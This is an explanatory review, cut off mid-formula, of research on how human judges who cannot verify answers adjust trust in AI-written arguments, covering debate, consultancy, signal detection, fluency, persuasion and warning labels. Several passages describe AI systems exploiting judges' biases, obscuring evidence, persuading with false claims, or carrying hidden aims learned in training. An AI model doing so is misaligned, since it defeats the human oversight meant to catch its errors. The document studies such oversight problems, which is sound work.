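# How Human Judges Adjust Their Trust in AI Arguments over Repeated Exposure

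## What it means for a judge to recalibrate trust

People recalibrate their trust in a source when experience brings how much they rely on it closer to how reliable it actually is. Researchers first studied this in operators of automated machinery, who had to decide when to depend on their instruments. People who decide whether to accept arguments written by AI systems now face the same problem.

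Suppose a company employs someone to read an AI system's answers to questions in molecular biology. Each answer comes with an argument of about a page, and the employee accepts or rejects thirty answers a day for months. The employee has a general science degree and no laboratory, so they can't repeat the work. Some of the arguments are sound and some are not, but all of them read well. After a few weeks the employee will certainly have an opinion of the system, but their decisions may not have improved.

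### Judges who cannot check the answer

The employee is a judge, someone who decides whether to accept an answer after hearing arguments for it. AI developers need judges because they train their systems partly on human verdicts, and the systems increasingly have knowledge that the judges lack. Supervising a system under those conditions is called scalable oversight. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people rating a model's outputs cannot tell true from false, training on their ratings will produce a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) add in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges rely on prior beliefs and biases, which an advanced system may learn to exploit.

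The job of judging AI arguments full time is still partly hypothetical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. But an engineer who approves AI-written code without understanding all of it is already in much the same position as the employee above.

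Most of the experiments use one of two procedures. In the first, debate, two experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell who has the better case. In Michael and colleagues' version, the question was about a science fiction story, roughly 28,000 characters long, that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation that the judge could trust to be genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop.

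Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In experiments, the consultant's answer is right half the time, which makes the two procedures comparable but also makes the consultant far less reliable than many real systems. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges saw as much text per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where the judge also faces one expert and no opponent. Their judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy.

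Few of these experiments were designed to study learning. Carro and colleagues, for instance, gave each participant only one debate so that one case would not influence their judgment of the next. This design suited their purpose, but it gave judges no chance to recalibrate.

Psychologists have a much older procedure, the judge-adviser experiment, which does lend itself to repetition. The judge makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a revised estimate. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets that measure the effect of the advice in the same way:

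weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 600 km from an adviser and settles on 460 km, the judge has moved 60 km out of a possible 200 km, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The weight is negative when a judge moves away from the advice and above 1 when a judge overshoots it, though *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps less than 5%. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because there is no distance to move.

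Judges typically give advice a weight of around 0.3, lower than the 0.5 that would usually serve them best when the adviser is about as good as they are. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate over someone else's "egocentric discounting". It is different from the kind of discounting that matters for oversight, discussed below.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is an attitude, the judge's belief about how reliable a source is, and is measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how often or how far the judge follows the source, and is measured by the weight of advice. Either can be high while the other is low. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice, and that people who distrust a system may have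 to rely on it anyway.

Researchers do not always distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies of the two largely take the same measurement, such as how often users follow the AI's predictions. An experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, shows the risk of treating one as a stand-in for the other. Participants never learned the correct answers. In the fifth and last conversation, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier ones persuaded people about as often as one that had been right in all four. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, people who had dealt with the wrong assistant reported more errors than those who had dealt with the right one, which would have reassured an organisation that had only the questionnaire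 to go by.

Confidence is a third, separate matter, and it is well calibrated when a judge's stated probabilities match the results, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. Michael and colleagues encouraged this by scoring judges on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who gave the correct answer 80% scored about −0.3, one who gave it 20% scored about −2.3, and one who gave it 1% scored about −6.6. Under this rule, a judge who is 80% sure maximizes their expected score by saying 80%.

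A judge can be well calibrated and still know very little. A judge who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the stated confidence to tell which verdicts are wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to be surer when right than when wrong. Its usual measure, meta-d′, expresses how well confidence separates a judge's right verdicts from the wrong ones, in the same units as d′, which is explained below. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows roughly how much of the information the judge picked up is reflected in the judge's confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity matters in the AI too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives conditions under which people decide better with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than with a more accurate AI whose confidence does not.

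Good confidence calibration does not show that a judge relies on a source to the right degree. A judge who ignores a source that is right 95% of the time, flips a coin instead, and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but would be right far more often by following the source.

Accepting arguments as often as the source is right is also not enough, because a judge's accuracy depends on which arguments they accept. Suppose there are two possible answers and the source is right 70% of the time. A judge who accepts a random 70% of its arguments will be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas one who accepts all of them will be right in 70%. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance,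 and the same judge can do both.

### Discounting and discrimination

Experience can lead a judge to discount a source, accepting fewer of its arguments whether they are true or false. It can also improve the judge's discrimination, which is the ability to accept the source's true arguments and reject its false ones. Either change may make the judge look harder to fool.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides a way to separate them. The theory assumes that every argument leaves the judge with some impression of soundness, weak or strong. True arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, because some true arguments look feeble and some false ones look excellent. The judge sets a threshold and accepts whatever passes it. In the simplest version the impressions form two bell curves of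 equal width, and two numbers describe the judge completely:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for true arguments) − z(acceptance rate for false arguments)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for true arguments) + z(acceptance rate for false arguments)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The sensitivity d′ measures discrimination. It is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero for a judge who cannot tell true from false. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one, and discounting raises it.

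Accuracy alone doesn't separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and so gets 84% right overall. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they tell old faces from new about equally well, and the second person scores lower because they say "old" too readily.

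*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the same analysis for people who look for errors in AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who take advice from AI.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A judge begins by accepting 90% of true arguments and 50% of false ones, which makes d′ about 1.28 and c about −0.64. After some bad experiences the judge becomes warier, which raises c by 0.5 but leaves d′ unchanged. The judge now accepts about 78% of true arguments and 31% of false ones. The last row of the table shows a judge who instead kept c at its original value and improved d′ by 0.5.

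| Judge | Accepts true arguments | Accepts false arguments | d′ | c | Accuracy if half are false | Accuracy if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 88% |
| After discounting | 78% | 31% | 1.28 | −0.14 | 74% | 78% |
| After better discrimination | 94% | 40% | 1.78 | −0.64 | 77% | 92% |

If half the arguments are false, as in a consultancy experiment, the warier judge does better, with accuracy rising from 70% to about 74%. If only 5% are false, the same change in the judge lowers accuracy from 88% to about 78%, because the judge rejects many sound arguments to catch a few false ones. The break-even point is at about 38% false arguments. A more sceptical judge is therefore not always more accurate, and an experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time will tend to make scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more reliable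 AI.

The example also shows that a judge can change how much they rely on a source without recalibrating. When the source is right half the time, discounting lowers the judge's overall acceptance rate from 70% to about 55%, which is closer to the source's accuracy. But discounting a source that is right 95% of the time lowers the rate from 88% to about 76%, moving it further from the source's accuracy.

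Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in oversight they are seldom equally harmful. With 5% false arguments and a d′ of 1.28, a judge maximizes accuracy by accepting almost every argument. About 95% of the verdicts are then correct, but about 95% of the false arguments get through, so the judge provides almost no oversight. If accepting a false argument does nineteen times the harm of rejecting a true one, the greater harm offsets the rarity of false arguments. The best criterion is then the midpoint, c = 0, which is stricter than even the warier judge's criterion in the table. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, build a similar rule into a benchmark for language models, in which even a reliable partner's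 work may deserve a check if an error would be severe.

So discounting can be the right response, depending on the error rates and the harm each kind of mistake does. But a judge who cannot check the answers usually doesn't know either of these. Getting better at telling true arguments from false ones is safer. The judge in the last row of the table does better than the discounter at both error rates, and also when false arguments are rare and nineteen times as harmful.

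Real people do not always start out as lenient as the invented judge. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to it in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, they would often have gained from being less suspicious. However, the advice consisted only of labels and probabilities, and a page of argument may well affect people differently.

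Measuring d′ requires cases with known answers as well as the judge's verdicts. In ordinary oversight work, these cases have to come from audit items mixed unannounced into the judge's workload. The items must include true arguments as well as false ones, because a judge who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a set of only false arguments. Wixted complains that psychologists still make the equivalent mistake surprisingly often. There must also be enough items. If a judge catches all of five false arguments, the acceptance rate for false arguments is zero and z has no finite value, so analysts apply a small correction in place of evidence they do not have. If the assumption of equal bell curves fails, researchers can vary the threshold or ask for confidence ratings, then plot the acceptance rate for true arguments against the rate for false ones. The area under that curve measures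 discrimination with fewer assumptions.

The effect of a change in trust also depends on the judge's task. In consultancy the judge hears one case and says yes or no to it, so a blanket change in trust directly changes the verdicts. In debate the judge picks the stronger of two cases, and a judge who comes to distrust both debaters equally still has to choose one. Wixted notes that a forced choice like this leaves no criterion to account for, which makes percent correct a fair measure. Discounting therefore has little effect in a debate, and improvement has to come from discrimination (or from shedding some irrelevant habit, such as favouring whoever speaks last).

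In automation research, complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. It can lower d′ as well as make a judge's criterion more lenient, because a judge who stops reading carefully notices less of what separates sound arguments from unsound ones. Adopting a stricter criterion later will not restore d′.

### What a judge could learn from

A judge has three possible sources of evidence about whether an argument deserved acceptance. Jones and colleagues discuss all three.

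The most direct form of feedback is ground truth, where an authoritative source gives the judge the correct answer after each verdict. Over repeated verdicts, the judge builds up a track record for the AI, which is the history of its right and wrong answers as far as the judge has seen them. The judge can use this record to estimate how often the AI is right and set the criterion for accepting its arguments accordingly. To identify which future arguments are false, the judge would also have to review the AI's failures and work out what was wrong with them. Whether people do this when they have thirty more arguments to read is an empirical question.

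Outside the laboratory, ground-truth feedback is scarce. Jones and colleagues observe that people mostly consult AI about things they do not know. The outcome of financial or career advice may not be clear for years, by which time many other causes have affected it, and some historical or political questions are never settled. Michael and colleagues told their judges the answer after every debate so that the judges could correct their strategy, but acknowledged that a deployed system might not be able to do this. Even with feedback on every trial, people in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* gave their own opinions too much weight, although they did adjust to the quality of their advisers.

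The judge can also check an argument against existing knowledge. The employee with the general science degree may know that a certain protein does not occur in plants, and will notice without anyone's help when an argument assumes that it does. The judge also learns something about the source, and may reasonably apply that lesson to arguments on unfamiliar topics. But the inference holds only if the source is about as reliable on questions the judge can check as on those the judge cannot. If a system is accurate on familiar topics and unreliable on others, the judge will learn to trust it on the topics where that trust is least needed.

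Judges who cannot check the facts can still look for signs of falsehood in the argument itself. An argument may contradict itself, use pressure in place of evidence, or change style when the facts are against it. If judges could learn to read such signs, they would get better at telling true arguments from false ones, even on questions where they know nothing and never learn the answer. Scalable oversight has to plan for such questions. But the signs help only if they correlate with falsehood, and some of the most effective ways to mislead leave few signs in the text. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, about half of the judges' errors came from consultants who had obscured the relevant evidence, and a judge who has not read the story has trouble noticing a missing passage. Training makes the problem worse if it rewards a system for winning the judge's acceptance, because the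 system is then rewarded for removing any sign that judges learn to catch.

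## Why fluent and confident arguments are believed, and what repetition does to that

A judge who cannot check an argument still forms an impression of it, and much of that impression comes from how easily the argument reads. This ease is usually called fluency, but the word can refer to either processing fluency or polish. Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in, which depends on the reader as well as the text. Polish depends only on the text and includes clean grammar, a sensible order and a confident tone. Polish usually makes a text easier to take in, but a polished page full of unfamiliar facts is still hard to read, and even a clumsy sentence becomes easy after several readings.

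A good argument has true premises that support its conclusion, and neither kind of fluency provides that. If someone took a sound argument about how a drug binds to a protein and swapped in the name of a different protein, the argument would become worthless but remain just as easy to read.

### How ease becomes a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people short statements with no supporting argument, such as "Osorno is in Chile". The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often, although the colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true.

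The usual explanation is that people feel how easy a statement is to take in without noticing where the ease comes from, and treat it as evidence that the statement is true. This habit is reasonable in everyday life, because people tend to hear a true statement more often than any particular false alternative, and statements they have heard before are easier to take in.

Repetition makes statements more believable through the same habit. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, asked people to rate how true plausible statements were on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7. The ratings of statements that appeared only once showed no such rise. Psychologists call this increase in belief the illusory truth effect, or the repetition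 effect.

*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who, on a later test, knew the right answer. Participants read a series of statements and later judged the truth of old and new ones. Some were claims that most participants could have identified as false, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. The results fitted a model in which people consult their knowledge only when they do not rely on how easy a statement is to process. A judge with a general science degree may therefore accept a familiar-sounding claim that the degree equipped them to reject.

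Experience can reverse the tendency to judge easily read statements true, however. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained people on a set of statements in which the false ones were easier to read. Afterwards, they tended to judge easily read statements false. So people can learn how ease of reading relates to truth if they find out which statements are true and if the true and false ones differ in ease. If an AI system writes its right and wrong answers equally well, a judge cannot learn to tell them apart by how easily they read, even with feedback on every case.

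In signal detection terms, if true and false arguments are equally fluent, fluency raises the judge's impression of each by the same amount. This leaves d′ unchanged but has the same effect as a more lenient threshold. The invented judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of true arguments and 50% of false ones. If fluency raises every impression by half a standard deviation, the judge will accept about 96% of the true arguments and 69% of the false ones. Learning to discount fluency by exactly that amount would return the judge to 90% and 50%, but it would not increase d′.

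### Longer answers and more claims

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in people who read AI-written explanations. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most lacked expertise in the subjects, as an overseer of AI might.

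In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, readers gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is an area under the curve of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. If the bell curves have equal width, the readers' d′ was between 0.3 and 0.4 and the models' was about 1. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the usable information the models had about their own errors.

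The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The barest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers grew more confident with each increase in length, but the extra words didn't help them tell whether an answer was right. The area under the curve, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the barest version, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect.

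Confident wording also had a strong effect. Readers thought an answer was less likely to be correct when the explanation began with an expression of uncertainty, and more likely when it began with one of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, and in those cases readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A confident tone can therefore be a useful sign if someone ties it to the model's actual chance of being right. Even so, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the selected cases, because recognizing a doubtful answer did not give them a better one.

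GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models are more accurate and more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and stood to earn cash bonuses. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

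Most of the AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%.

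False claims appeared to persuade about as well as true ones. People did not notice them either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These listeners were giving opinions on policy and nobody had asked them to look for errors, so a judge who is looking for them might do better. But the judge would have to find them without access to the facts, while reviewing thirty arguments a day.

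It is less clear why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that persuades a given listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be the same kind of shortcut as taking ease for truth. Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, but they do count against another one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the AI's advantage to wording that expresses more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, and adjusting for such wording did not shrink the AI systems' lead.

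### Arguing back

A long message that arrives at once also leaves little time to think of objections, and people who believe they are talking to a machine may not try to think of any. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue against their first position. Some participants believed their partner was a person, and others believed it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were persuaded more.

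Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in arguing with an AI, because they regard its position as fixed. Arguing makes people rehearse the reasons for what they already think, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. In support of this, the AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when the AI sent a message that participants couldn't answer.

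Other experiments do not all agree. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they thought it was a machine or a person. People may argue differently over facts than over tastes, but the two results have not been reconciled. Research by Tormala and Lu, summarised in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests a different reason for lowered resistance. People were more receptive to opposing messages when they believed an AI had written them, because they considered it better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

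How much this matters for oversight depends on the procedure. An employee who reads a page of argument and accepts or rejects it is like Tomaino's participants who received the one-way message. A judge in a consultancy can answer back, and might be more critical if told to try to change the consultant's mind. But arguing back protects the judge's first opinion, right or wrong, so the judge may also resist true arguments.

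Expertise seems to give people little protection against persuasion. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic and probability higher were more often right at first, but were no harder to persuade afterwards. Participants who enjoyed careful thought tended to be more resistant, perhaps because the counterarguments were so dense with information. Yet *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) links the same trait to greater susceptibility, so an organisation could not safely use it to select judges.

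### What to expect by the hundredth case

Psychologists have three well-known accounts of how persuasion changes with experience or time, and these lead to different predictions about a judge who has read ninety-nine arguments from the same system.

The most hopeful account is Friestad and Wright's (1994) *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once someone recognises a behaviour as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a shop assistant's compliment means something different to a customer who realises that it is part of the sale. By the hundredth case, the judge should have recognised the confident opening and the long list of facts as tactics, and should be harder to move than at the start, unless training has changed the system's tactics. But if the system's true arguments use the same tactics as often as its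 false ones, recognising the tactics only makes the judge discount true and false arguments alike.

Repetition can make judges more likely to believe an AI system's claims, but mainly the claims they have read before. The hundredth argument is usually about a new question, so most of its claims are new too. But a system that answers questions in one field all day is likely to reuse background claims. A judge who has read in cases 12, 40 and 77 that a certain test works reliably in plant tissue will find the claim more believable in case 100, whether or not it is true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter raised belief most, with smaller and smaller gains after that, so most of the harm comes early. Familiarity with a system's style may also make its new arguments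 easier to read and therefore easier to believe, but experiments on repeated statements do not establish this.

In the sleeper effect, a reader finds an argument strong but discounts it after learning that its source is unreliable. Weeks later, the reader remembers the argument better than the reason for doubting it, and belief rises. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the experiments and found that this happens mainly when both the argument and the reason for doubt made a strong impression at first. The rise was larger when the reason for doubt came after the argument, and when people were able or motivated to think about the argument.

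Judges who receive ground-truth feedback closely fit the conditions for the sleeper effect, because they read an argument carefully and learn that it was false only after giving a verdict. The effect predicts that by case 100, a claim they rejected in case 12 may feel like something they know, and they may use it to check the new argument. It does not predict that they will be too lenient towards the new argument in general, because they can see its source.

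Researchers have tested only parts of this with AI arguments. Liu and colleagues found that an AI persuader's influence waned over repeated interactions. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this decline, but seeing the AI make mistakes would also produce it. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* reports that people's convictions changed little despite repeated exposure to AI arguments, which gives no support to the idea that familiarity alone wins people over. The paper does not show whether repeating a particular claim made it more credible, which is the repetition effect.

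Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is ordinary forgetting. It does not test the sleeper effect, because nobody had given the participants a reason to discount what they had heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or increase it.

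### Labels and warnings

Recognising persuasion may make people resist it, but an organisation does very little to speed this up by simply telling judges that an AI wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), mentions an experiment in which a label did weaken political arguments.

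Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of telling people that a persuader is an AI separately from the effect of revealing its purpose. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label like the one the European Union has designed for AI-generated content. Participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so, moved only 6.3 points.

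The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had been talking to an AI. Anyone whose job is to oversee an AI would know this too. People who read the instructions did learn something new. They reported arguing back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as Friestad and Wright's model would predict. However, the instructions revealed the purpose, the method and the concealment all at once, so it is impossible to tell which made people wary.

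A warning about AI persuasion can work without revealing the model's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. This short text cut the persuasive effect of the following conversation by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no significant difference. The absolute benefit was smaller than the percentage suggests, with a pooled reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

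Neither experiment shows that warned people judge better. The topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the chatbots were always trying to persuade. Nobody measured whether participants still accepted true claims while rejecting false ones, so warned participants may simply have discounted whatever the chatbot said. Orchinik and Rand find it somewhat reassuring that their warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, and suggest that its effect was specific to persuasion. But this does not show that people would still rely on a sound argument. Orchinik and Rand also call for research into making people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

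Another practical limit to disclosing a system's purpose is that someone has to know it. A company can reveal the instructions it gave a chatbot, but it cannot reveal an undiscovered aim that a system picked up in training, which is one of the things oversight is supposed to catch. A general warning avoids this problem because it describes only what such systems may do.

Both experiments measured attitudes straight after a single conversation, so they could not have detected a sleeper effect or shown how long a warning's effect lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure may become less effective as users get used to it, and a judge who sees the same notice above thirty arguments a day could easily stop reading it. Some people miss such notices even the first time. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German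 experiment in which only about 42% of the people who read a nutrition text labelled as AI-written reported that it had mentioned a source.

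## How people learn an adviser's quality from its record

A track record describes one particular system, unlike a warning about AI systems in general. How much a few right or wrong answers should change the judge's opinion of that system depends on what the judge believed beforehand, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate the change.

### What an ideal learner would do

Suppose an adviser gives the right answer with some fixed probability that the judge does not know. The judge can express a belief about that probability as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. These work like a tally of right and wrong answers that the judge carries in before the real record begins. After r right answers and w wrong ones,

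expected accuracy = (a + r) / (a + b + r + w)

A judge whose initial trust is equivalent to having seen an adviser succeed 8 times and fail twice expects 80% accuracy. After four straight errors, this judge still expects 57% (8/14). A judge who starts from 1 success and 1 failure, and so considers every level of accuracy equally likely, expects 17% (1/6) after the same four errors.

| Starting belief | Expected accuracy at first | After one error | After four errors | After four right answers |
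|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 50% | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 80% | 73% | 57% | 86% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 80% | 79% | 77% | 81% |

All three judges have learned exactly what the evidence justifies, so trust that lasts through a run of errors can come from a strong prior belief as well as from poor learning. The judge who started from 8 and 2 might behave the same way after four errors, because following a source that is right 57% of the time still beats guessing when there are two possible answers and the judge has no idea which is right. The expected accuracy falls below 50% only after the seventh straight error.

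Researchers can separate a strong prior from poor learning by comparing people who have seen different records. The judge in the middle row expects 86% accuracy after four right answers and 57% after four errors, while someone who has learned nothing expects the same accuracy after either record. It also helps to ask people how accurate they think the adviser is, because that belief can change a lot before their behaviour does. Longer records help too. If an adviser gets only 10 of its first 50 answers right, the judge who started from 8 and 2 expects 30% and the one who started from 1 and 1 expects 21%, which removes most of their initial disagreement.

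Short records can mislead even an ideal learner. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, about one judge in six will see it get most of its first five answers wrong.

The tally also doesn't measure how serious each error is, so an adviser that is slightly better than the alternative in nine cases and disastrously worse in the tenth still scores nine out of ten. People seem prone to overlook the size of errors too. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, participants with experience of a choice tended to advise others to take the option that did better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

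### Reputations among human advisers

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports the classic experiments on how advisers gain and lose a reputation. People estimated the dates of historical events, saw an adviser's estimates and then revised their own. Some advisers tended to be close to the true date and others far from it. People gave the advice less weight than their own opinion (the egocentric discounting described earlier), but they responded to its quality. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

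An ideal learner would show some of this unevenness. For a judge who starts from a tally of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, one error lowers the adviser's expected accuracy by 7 points, while one success raises it by less than 2. But if the judge starts from 2 right and 8 wrong, a single success raises expected accuracy by 7 points. The order of events also makes no difference to a tally, so ten right answers followed by ten wrong ones should leave the same impression as the reverse. If reputations in general fall more easily than they rise, counting alone can't explain it.

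*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that egocentric discounting may be a form of caution. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting too readily can end very badly. A habit that slightly lowers their earnings in an experiment may leave them better off in everyday life. The same could be true of being slow to forgive an adviser, although this extends the paper's argument and the experiments did not test it.

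Another explanation of egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that discounting does more harm when several advisers are available, because people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two of them or eight. In their experiments, participants estimated the calorie content of foods. Those who could not form their own estimate before seeing other people's were more accurate and less confident than those who could.

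Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people could learn about an adviser without feedback, because some guesses are plainly implausible. Someone who is fairly sure that the Suez Canal opened between 1850 and 1900 can tell, without seeing the answer, that an adviser who says 1740 is wrong. In their review of this work, Jones and colleagues note that such learning occurs when, for instance, the adviser is much less accurate than the judge.

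That is a serious limit for oversight, where the adviser usually knows more than the judge. Implausible answers expose a terrible adviser but do little to help the judge tell a good one from an excellent one, because 1865 and 1885 both look reasonable to someone who is unsure of the date. To recognize an implausible answer, the judge also has to know roughly what the right answer is. The employee with the general science degree perhaps knows the rough size of a cell, but not roughly how tightly a new drug binds to its target.

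### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A judge without feedback can also notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people treat agreement as evidence of the adviser's accuracy, and give it more weight when they are confident in their own answer. They tested this with a simple visual task and computer-generated advisers whose accuracy and tendency to agree they could control.

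The method is sound under certain conditions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

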